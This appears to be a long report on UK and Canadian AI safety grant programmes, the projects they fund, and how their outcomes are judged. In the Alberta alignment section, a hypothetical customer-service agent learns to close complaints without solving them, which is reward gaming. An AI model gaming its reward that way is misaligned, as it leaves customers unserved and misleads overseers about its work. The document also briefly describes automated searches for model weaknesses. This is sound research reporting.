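Process safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous substances at sites such as refineries. Engineers use several layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster. Their risk calculations are valid only if the layers fail independently, and AI may link the layers so that they fail together.

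Suppose a tank has two safeguards against high pressure, an alarm for the operators and an automatic relief valve, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in one emergency out of 10,000. The company then buys an AI product that uses the same pressure sensor to hide nuisance alarms and to schedule maintenance for the valve. If a tenth of the alarm failures now come from bad sensor readings that also made the valve miss maintenance and fail, both safeguards will fail in about one emergency out of 1,000. An inspector who checked each safeguard separately might see no change in its failure rate.

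Martin Thomson of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and Richard Waine of Emlyn Square lead SAFEHAZ, a project on AI at hazardous sites. Two HSE statements may describe it, though the name SAFEHAZ does not appear in either. By the end of 2025, HSE had secured funding from the UK AI Security Institute for a feasibility study on AI in the supply chain for technologies that help meet net zero targets. In a later account of its work, HSE said it had examined how AI interacts with process safety and systemic safety at sites with major accident hazards, again with the institute's support. HSE gave no findings in either statement, and five web searches found no report.

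This project could influence companies more directly than the other eight because a regulator, HSE, holds the grant. The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, so it already covers AI. Companies must assess the risks of any AI that affects safety at work and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE can therefore tell companies what it expects without waiting for a new law. It planned to publish guidance on AI in 2026/27 and to research cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to a machine) in major hazard industries. It did not say that the guidance would use results from the grant.

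Many companies have started developing or using AI without waiting for guidance. A separate HSE report drew on about 250 case studies of AI development and use, according to HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* (2025). The uses included maintenance and the control of process plant, the two functions that the product in the example combines.

### Laboratories that run their own experiments

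In a self-driving laboratory, AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto is designing a safety system for such laboratories in chemistry, using ideas from the aerospace industry. Brooks described its three parts as a digital twin, a group of AI agents that oversee safety, and a physical black box like an aircraft's.

A digital twin is a computer model that sensors keep up to date with the real laboratory. If the model predicts that a flask will reach 60°C after a minute but the thermometer shows 75°C, the software could stop the robot from adding more of a chemical before the reaction gets out of control. The predictions will be least reliable for reactions that nobody has tried before, which are the ones such a laboratory is built to test. A refinery has years of records from the same process, so its engineers know much better what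 to expect.

Brooks did not explain how the agents would divide their work. One agent might check that two chemicals are safe to mix while another checks that the ventilation is running. If all the agents use the same language model, they may make the same mistake, and a third or fourth agent would add little protection. A fixed temperature limit that no agent can change might add more protection.

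The black box would help investigators after an accident, though it cannot prevent one, provided it stored the agents' instructions as well as the sensor readings. With temperature readings alone, investigators could see that a flask overheated but not why the software kept heating it. Other laboratories would benefit only if the laboratory that had the accident shared its recording, as airlines have to do with crash investigators. Aspuru-Guzik hopes the design will lead to widespread safety benchmarks.

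### Two projects without a single sector

Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal leads a project with Lei Ma and Randy Goebel of the University of Alberta on safety assurance for multimodal models, which combine different kinds of input, such as text and images. Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team planned benchmarks, tests and evaluation frameworks for robots, software coding and self-driving cars. According to Brooks, existing methods cannot handle the complexity of these models.

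A model may handle each input correctly and still get the combination wrong. Suppose a worker tells a warehouse robot to "put that bottle with the others". The robot could interpret the sentence and identify the bottle correctly, yet still put bleach with juice. Testing 50 instructions and 200 scenes separately would take 250 tests. Testing every instruction in every scene would take 10,000, and more if the tests also varied the lighting or added a second worker.

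The three uses also need different evidence. An engineer can run AI-written code in a test environment and throw it away if it fails, but a car has to respond correctly the first time it meets a situation on the road. Covering all three "end to end", as Brooks put it, is ambitious for a one-year grant of C$100,000. A benchmark for one of them would be more realistic.

The other project is BRA(AI)N, short for "Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation". Farhana Ferdousi Liza and Katherine Deane of the University of East Anglia lead it with Shoaib Ahmed of the University of Sussex Business School. The UK AI Security Institute said its awards covered healthcare, finance, law, education, transport and high-hazard industries. The titles of other projects match every field on that list except education, so BRA(AI)N may be the education project, though this is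 a guess.

UEA said that Liza's grant, worth about £205,000, would help to make AI systems safer and strengthen defences against cyber-attacks and deepfakes. That description could apply equally to a school, a bank or a hospital. Four web searches and one search for papers found no output from the project, so its sector remains unknown.

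## Funded research on privacy and the reliability of models

The last six of the 40 projects, three British and three Canadian, are the closest to ordinary model safety research. The three Canadian teams want to test models or change how they behave, which the British call for proposals excluded. One British team protects the computers that models run on, another measures what models can infer from photographs, and the third studies wearable devices. Only the third team's project is mainly about how AI affects the people around it. The first two British teams have published papers that credit the UK AI Security Institute.

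### Asking a question that the operator cannot read

Encryption usually protects a question sent to a chatbot on its way to the data centre and in storage. But the computer has to decrypt the question to answer it, and whoever runs the machine could then read it. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' records on rented computers may decide this is too risky.

Confidential computing deals with this problem by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a computer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the processor shuts out even the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among many customers. A private question is then processed in five steps:

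1. The cloud company starts the environment. The processor encrypts its memory and computes a short fingerprint of the code and settings inside. If anyone changed a line of that code, the fingerprint would change too.
2. The user's device sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprint, so the company cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
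3. The device checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the fingerprint matches the expected software. Engineers call this remote attestation.
4. If the check succeeds, the device encrypts the question with a key that only the environment can use. The model's owner can protect the model in the same way. According to the CCC, an industry group for confidential computing, the owner's keys stay locked away if attestation fails.
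5. The environment decrypts the question, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer.

The operator handles only encrypted data but may still learn secrets. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists attacks that expose them through the timing of a processor's cache or patterns of memory use. The user also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the graphics chip adds less than 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and almost none for one with 70 billion. Several companies already sell confidential inference. In their C3Infer project at Imperial College London, Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi therefore started from a working technology and looked for what it leaves exposed.

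### Controlling where the data goes next

Attestation proves which code an environment started with, but it doesn't limit where that code sends the data. This matters more for AI agents than for older software, because an agent may write new code while it works, which nobody can inspect in advance.

Suppose a hospital uses one company's agent, which queries a second company's language model, and both run on a cloud company's computers. The hospital trusts the agent's maker but not the other two companies. It can put the agent and the model in separate confidential virtual machines, but these normally have to communicate through memory that the cloud company can see, so they must encrypt every message.

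Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, changed the firmware of Arm's design for confidential computing so that confidential virtual machines can share a protected area of memory. The change added about 6% to the firmware's code. Passing messages through this memory took 4.5 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting them, depending on the comparison. Sharing one copy of a model cut memory use by 44.4%, from 7.8 GB to 4.3 GB, for three machines running a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, and by 16.6% for two running GPT-2.

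The memory savings are probably more useful to a chatbot's users than the faster messages, which would help more with video or large files. GPT-2 took 13.4 seconds to answer with or without shared memory, and encrypting a typed question takes a tiny fraction of that time. The models tested are also old and small. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and OpenAI had reached GPT-5 by 2025. Abdollahi and colleagues expect sharing larger models to save more memory, but they did not test any.

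CAEC still requires the machines that share memory to trust one another. Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, removed that requirement with a system called Mica, in which the firmware enforces rules about which machines may communicate. The hospital could let the model exchange data only with the agent, and let the agent reach the outside world only through a small gateway program that the hospital has checked. The model's code would then have no route for sending a patient's record to its maker. The hospital can also request a single attestation report covering the whole group of machines and their rules before it hands over any records.

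Mica made the machines 2–4% slower to start. Loading the rules took about 1.5 seconds, and producing the group report took about a quarter of a second for two machines and 0.6 seconds for three. These delays are all occasional. The firmware grew by 7%, but the amount of application code a customer has to trust fell by a factor of two to three.

The rules control where data can go, but they don't control what it contains. If the hospital lets the agent search a drug database, a faulty agent could still put a patient's name in the search, so the gateway must also check the contents of each request. Mica does not stop timing attacks either. The project's full title includes the word "certified", but a report of this kind certifies where data can go, not whether the model's summary of a record is correct.

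Both teams measured speed on an emulator running on a small hobbyist computer, because chips with Arm's design were not commercially available at the time. The approach will not transfer easily to the chips that cloud companies use now. CAEC could not run on AMD's hardware without a new chip, because AMD ties each protected page of memory to one virtual machine. Intel would have to change its firmware.

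c3infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, the project website, lists these two papers, a short vision paper from 2025 and the code, which is on GitHub. The two main papers also credit a UKRI fellowship and an Amazon award, so the institute paid for only part of the work. The CAEC paper gives the institute's grant number as UKRI833, which is further evidence that UKRI849, the King's College London grant, came from the same programme.

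### Finding where someone took a photograph

PRIV-LOC examines a privacy risk that confidential computing cannot reduce, because the threat is the model's user. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can often infer where someone took a photograph. A stalker could use one to find the street visible through a window in a holiday photo a stranger posted.

Shoaib Ehsan at the University of Southampton leads the project with Jack Stilgoe and Michael Milford. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of photographs in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (August 2025). They removed the location data stored in the files and asked each model to name the country, city, neighbourhood and coordinates, with reasons. The table shows how often four of the models came close enough to the true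 location.

| Photographs | Counted as correct | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to social media posts | Within 1 km | 61% | 60% | 50% | 36% |
| Flickr, 237 photos | Within 1 km | 23.2% | 19.0% | 18.6% | 10.1% |
| Flickr, 3,000 photos | Within 1 km | 19.1% | 12.5% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Street views from around the world | Within 100 km | 11.6% | 4.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% |

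The models did far worse on street views, even though a 100 km radius covers 10,000 times the area of a 1 km radius. Grainge and colleagues concluded that the models are better at locating people's surroundings than places in general, which makes them more useful for surveillance than for disaster response. Another explanation is that about 85% of the photographs resembling social media posts contain text. A model that can match a café's name to its address does not need to recognise anything else. About half of those photographs also come from the United States, whereas the street views come from all over the world.

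The 61% figure may also be less precise than it looks, because the researchers probably used only about 100 of the set's 1,000 photographs. All 25 models' scores on the set are whole percentages, which would be extremely unlikely if the researchers had used every photograph. With about 100 photographs, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, and GPT-4.1's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet would amount to one photograph.

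Some models often failed to give coordinates, largely because they refused to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini failed 61.4% of the time and o3 33.1%, but the company's GPT-4.1 always answered. Refusals therefore gave little protection, since a stalker could switch models. They also block harmless requests, such as a family's request to identify the village in a grandparent's photograph. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* criticises blanket restrictions for this reason and argues that models should consider the context instead.

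GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have since replaced the three commercial models in the table. In September 2026, a separate team led from Fudan University tested a defence against these newer models (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Hiding in Plain Sight*). The team uses an image generator to make small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it. GeoCLIP, a model that matches pictures with GPS coordinates, helps them choose changes that disturb the clues to the location while the picture looks almost the same to a person. The five commercial models they tested then placed under 5% of the photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. For people who want to hide even the country, the researchers replace visible clues such as textures and objects, which cut the models' country-level accuracy to 20%.

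This defence came from outside the grant, although PRIV-LOC's full title refers to both assessing and mitigating the risk. The project's other traced output is the *Geolocation Privacy Challenge*, an online game in which players compete with eight models to guess locations. The game could teach people how much a photograph reveals, but it doesn't protect photographs they have already posted.

### People in front of someone else's camera

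In the WearAI project, Mark McGill and Tanaya Guha of the University of Glasgow and Richard Jones of the University of Edinburgh are studying the social risks of AI in smart wearables that respond to their surroundings. The AI Security Institute said the project would address the privacy concerns these devices raise.

If a man wearing smart glasses asks them to identify a woman at the next table in a café, confidential computing would keep his question secret from the cloud company but would not protect her. She also cannot alter the picture, because she did not take it and may not know it exists. Any protection would have to come from the device's design, the law or what people consider acceptable.

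One search for WearAI found only the institute's announcement, which is weak evidence that the team has published nothing.

### Removing pictures from a model's memory

Mijung Park's project at the University of British Columbia also concerns privacy, but deals with private information already in the model. It studies diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by adding noise to existing ones and practising removing it. The models can memorise some of these pictures, including, according to Brooks, details such as social security numbers.

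The surest way to remove a picture's influence from a model is to delete the picture from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but this is too expensive to do for every complaint. Park plans to develop cheaper methods that remove the influence of troublesome data and leave the model's other abilities intact. It is hard to prove that the data's influence is gone. A model that doesn't reproduce someone's passport photograph in response to 1,000 different requests might still do so in response to the next one.

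Explicit images, the project's other target, are harder to remove than a single photograph because a model may not need particular examples to produce them. It might be able to combine what it learned about bodies from medical drawings and beach photographs. Removing all of those drawings and photographs would also make the model worse at drawing doctors and swimmers.

### Monitoring and testing language models

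Yoshua Bengio's project tries to find the hidden reasons behind what a model says and does. It uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce many possible explanations, each with a probability that matches its score. If R(x) is the score of explanation x, then

P(x) = R(x) / (the sum of the scores of all possible explanations).

For example, an accounting agent might propose a payment to a new bank account because "the supplier has changed banks". Suppose the system gives a score of 6 to the explanation that the supplier really has changed banks, 3 to a fraudster having sent the new details, and 1 to a typing error. A system trained to find only the best explanation would accept the payment. A flow network would produce the three explanations 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so a guardrail could hold the payment because there is a 40% chance that something is wrong. In practice there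 are too many explanations to list, so the network learns to build them piece by piece.

The guardrail would depend on accurate scores. Nobody can look up the true reason behind most statements, so training might reward explanations that merely sound right.

Gauthier Gidel wants his automated search for weaknesses in language models to be more efficient than existing methods. Speed is useful because each update to a model can introduce new weaknesses, and human testers are too slow to start again every time. If the search finds nothing, either the model is strong or the search is poor, so developers would need to compare the results with those of skilled human testers. They would also need to test a retrained model on weaknesses left out of its training, since it may have learned to resist only the examples it was trained on. Attackers could also use an efficient search tool, so the team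 has to consider who should get it.

### Work at the three national institutes

CIFAR also publicises safety work at Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute. Davidson listed the Vector study of 11 AI models and Mila's AI Safety Studio among the projects "awarded in 2025", but CIFAR's 12 awards account for all the money she reported for that year, so the funding for the study and the studio must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the rest of CIFAR's C$27m or the institutes' own budgets. She did not name a funder for either.

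The funding of Amii's trust and safety team is equally unclear. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes a group of five that includes two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoctoral fellow. Lefaivre Škopac writes that the team made its progress "in tandem with" the CIFAR programme but does not say who pays the salaries. The team wants to use Amii's expertise in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to study weaknesses in frontier models and to design and test safeguards. It spent 2025 recruiting and setting priorities, and its new research projects were under way by January 2026.

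Mila's studio aims to create safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Testing one reply at a time could miss the main danger, because every message might be kind and accurate while a lonely teenager spends six hours a day talking to the chatbot and stops seeing friends.

The Vector Institute assessed the reliability and accuracy of the 11 models to find out whether they were safe for high-stakes uses. Davidson called the assessment a "landmark study" but gave no scores. Developers have probably replaced many of the models since, so a hospital choosing one now would need the same tests on current versions.

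## How results are judged and whether funding continued

The UK AI Safety Institute told applicants that it would judge the first phase of its grants mainly by whether it identified promising directions for larger grants in a second phase, and whether it helped grant holders and others in the field reach a shared understanding of systemic AI safety. Neither criterion requires every project to succeed. If the Coventry team had found that synthetic street scenes do not harm self-driving cars, the institute would have learned not to spend its next £1m on that problem.

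The institute did not explain how it would measure shared understanding. It could have given the 20 project leads the same ten proposals at the start and end of the year and asked which were systemic. If two leads typically agreed on six proposals at the start and nine at the end, that would probably mean the compulsory workshops had worked.

CIFAR requires written reports and presentations from its teams and expects them to attend its annual meeting, which lets it check whether they are doing the work they promised. The public mostly sees counts. Davidson summed up 2025 as more than 55 experts, 12 research projects and C$2.4m invested. That is four or five experts per project, and if the number of experts doubled by 2027, the field would probably have grown. But CIFAR could have published all three numbers when it announced the awards, so they don't show whether any project succeeded. Davidson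 also did not say who counts as an expert. The programme's directors concluded from the review that Canada was on the right track, but they were judging a programme they run.

The British institute's director used a similar measure in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), where he listed its funding schemes among ten achievements and wrote that they had attracted thousands of proposals. The number of proposals indicates how many researchers want funding, but little about how they use it.

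A better evaluation would measure what the grants caused. This is possible in Britain because 62 teams reached the final stage and lost, and an evaluator could find out how many of them did the research anyway. If, for example, 12 of the 20 winners and 25 of the 62 losers had published on their subject by 2027, the grants would seem to have raised the share from 40% to 60%. But with so few teams, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the panel presumably picked stronger proposals that were more likely to lead to papers anyway. The draw that the institute told applicants it might hold at the first stage would have removed this second problem, because only luck would separate the teams in the draw that went through from those that did not.

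### The second British phase

The first phase was meant to identify directions for larger grants, but there is no sign that the second phase, which would award them, has opened. The UK government had promised the rest of the £8.5m "in due course". When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) named the winners in spring 2025, it described their work for the next 12 months but did not mention further funding. AISI's *Grants*, from about June 2025, describes the scheme's objectives in the past tense, although the 20 projects were still under way.

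This silence in 2025 is weak evidence about whether funding would continue. The institute had planned to use the results of the first phase to choose what to fund next, and those results were not due until spring 2026. A new call later in 2026 would have fitted that plan. But in August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* told researchers only that the institute expected to run further academic grant programmes, and gave no subject or date.

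Twenty grants of £200,000 come to £4m, or 47% of the £8.5m. It is not known what happened to the other £4.5m. Some of it may have paid for running the competition. The institute's next scheme, the Challenge Fund, was worth £5m and covered some of the same topics, so the money may have gone there, but this is a guess based on the fund's size and timing.

A lack of money probably isn't what caused the delay. The missing £4.5m is about 7% of the £66m that DSIT, then the institute's parent department, allocated to it for 2025/26. DSIT's break-up in July 2026 is a more plausible obstacle to any new scheme. According to Computer Weekly, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", and asked ministers to ensure the institute kept its momentum.

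### The Challenge Fund

The institute launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, before it had finished announcing the systemic grants. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying the fund would support research on resisting misuse, keeping human oversight of autonomous systems and strengthening society against new threats. The last of these is close to systemic safety. The institute also wanted work on failures in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids.

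The terms differed from those of the systemic grants in ways that favoured universities and charities over companies. Foreign institutions could apply on their own, but businesses could not. Proposals had to offer research that would not happen without the money, which an evaluator would also check afterwards. Institute researchers also helped shortlisted teams improve their proposals before the final decision.

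Three months in, AISI had received over a hundred applications and a lot of feedback from potential applicants. It had planned to pay teams only when they finished, but switched to monthly payments in arrears. This means a small charity has to cover a researcher's salary for a month before being paid, rather than for a year.

The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts and some grants. The entry lists no winners, but Full Fact's report on misinformation shows that the institute awarded money from the fund.

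### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much larger and has a narrower subject. AISI's *Our priority research areas* requires projects to help either prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or design systems that do not attempt them. A study of whether doctors stop reading patients' notes would not qualify. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI still encouraged teams that had not won a systemic grant to look for opportunities in the new fund. It welcomed privacy or computer security work linked to AI safety, and non-technical bids that fitted the priorities.

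The first round was about as competitive as the systemic grants. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The main difference is that three-fifths of the finalists won, compared with a quarter in the systemic competition, which meant far fewer teams wrote a full proposal without getting a grant.

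AISI has confirmed the 60 projects but has described the £27m in two ways. In February 2026, it called the sum the total funding available. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* likewise describes £27m that "will now be made available". By August, AISI described over £27m as the amount awarded in the first round. If the later description is right, the average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the largest systemic grant, and the fund had little left for other projects.

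That might explain why the institute's plans for a second round changed. In February, it said the round would open in the summer, and it still expected this in March, but by August it thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

| | Systemic grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | £4m of a promised £8.5m | £5m | Over £15m at launch, later £27m |
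| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1m |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | Number unknown | 60 |
| Next round | Promised, no sign of it | None found | Promised for summer 2026, then "unlikely" that year |

Most outside comment on these schemes is about the Alignment Project. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, called the £15m (about $20m at the time) "a meaningful addition" to the field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had paid for about $12m of technical alignment and oversight work the year before. It disclosed that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder.

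In *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, however, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that £15m "doesn't seem huge" and was presumably less than Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI safety. Both this comparison and Transformer's may be right, because Transformer counted only technical work. The contributor also found the research agenda surprisingly broad and theoretical. After the fund had grown to £27m, Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, asked whether spending on safety could keep pace with the industry. The same doubt applies more strongly to a £4m scheme for hospitals, courts and power stations.

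### The Canadian alignment awards

Canada joined the Alignment Project at the start. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada dates the C$1m partnership with the British institute to July 2025. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, wrote that the money was "up to" that amount and only for Canadian research. According to Brooks, each of the four winners gets C$165,000 for one year, with computing resources, expert support and a possible second year.

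The first year therefore costs C$660,000. Extending all four projects would bring the total to C$1.32m, but Canada promised C$1m, which is enough to extend two.

Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, someone who tests 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of seeing it, but a service with 50 million conversations a day would produce about 50 such answers daily. Statisticians already have methods for estimating rare events, such as floods, and Jiang wants to apply similar methods to language models.

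Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether developers can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave after release. A customer service agent might learn to close complaints without solving them because its training rewarded closed complaints. A few hundred corrective examples might fix this, or might fix it only in cases like those examples. Kong plans to determine when such retraining is reliable and when developers need a more fundamental fix. Amii, which supports both Alberta researchers, gives the same terms for their awards as Brooks.

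The other two awards are at the University of Toronto. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist, is using simulated data from high-energy physics to study how AI learns. Kahn sets the quantities that produce the data, so he can check whether a model has discovered them, which he could not do with ordinary text. Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for guarantees that AI agents working together will not misbehave. The British systemic grant at King's College London addressed a similar problem by funding simulations of selfish agents.

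### How much of the Canadian money is committed

The awards announced so far account for about a sixth of CIFAR's C$27m.

| Awards | Committed |
|---|---|
| First Catalyst round, ten projects | C$1.0m |
| Two Solution Networks | C$1.4m |
| Four alignment awards | C$0.66m to C$1.0m |
| Second Catalyst round, eight projects | C$1.0m to C$1.12m |
| Total | C$4.06m to C$4.52m |
| Share of C$27m | 15% to 17% |

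The true share may be slightly lower, because Canada's International Development Research Centre pays for part of the Nigerian Pidgin network. But CIFAR may have made commitments it has not announced.

CIFAR is still far behind the pace needed to award its funding evenly over the agreement's term, 44% of which had passed by early October 2026. To award the remaining C$22.5m or so by 31 March 2029, it would have to commit about C$9m a year, roughly four times its rate so far. Two-year projects would have to start by the end of March 2027 to finish within the agreement, unless the government extends it.

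The latest known awards are the Catalyst Projects of March 2026. If CIFAR repeated the Solution Networks competition in April 2026 and takes as long to choose winners as it did the first time, it would name them in about November. Three more networks at C$700,000 each would raise the total to around C$6.4m, still under a quarter of the money.

It is unclear how much of the C$50m in the national strategy of 4 June 2026 will reach outside researchers. If the government divided it like the first C$50m, CIFAR would receive another C$27m. But after looking at the spending so far, the government might reasonably give more to the National Research Council or to the institute's own staff. It is also unclear whether the new C$50m adds to the original budget, which is the same size and runs to 2029.

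### A shift to alignment or an addition

In Britain, the order of events suggests that the institute moved from systemic safety to alignment. It took bids for systemic projects, changed its name in February 2025, announced the 20 winners by that April, and in July launched an alignment fund that grew to almost seven times the size of the systemic grants. No second phase of systemic grants appears to have followed. Beaumont described the new remit as clearer and more focused.

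The sums are weaker evidence than they look, because much of the £27m did not come from the British government. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian institutes. AISI did not publish its own share with the total, so the government may have spent much less than £27m on alignment grants. These grants also overlap a little with systemic safety. One of the 60 projects, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, deals partly with the institutions and rules around AI systems already in use.

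The institute also kept working on systemic risks, some through the Challenge Fund and others, such as overreliance and financial instability, through its own societal resilience team. Most likely, it moved much of this work in-house and directed most of its outside funding to alignment. That may be good for the research, since the team has access to models and officials that a university lacks, but it is a poor result for the 20 teams, which the institute had recruited to build a field outside government.

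Canada added alignment research without giving up its other AI safety work. Its contribution to alignment is at most a quarter of what CIFAR has committed. Three months after signing the partnership with Britain, CIFAR opened a call only for social scientists and humanities scholars, and it announced those awards about five weeks after the alignment awards. Its definition of AI safety had always included alignment, and Hadfield was already working on alignment with a first-round Catalyst grant.
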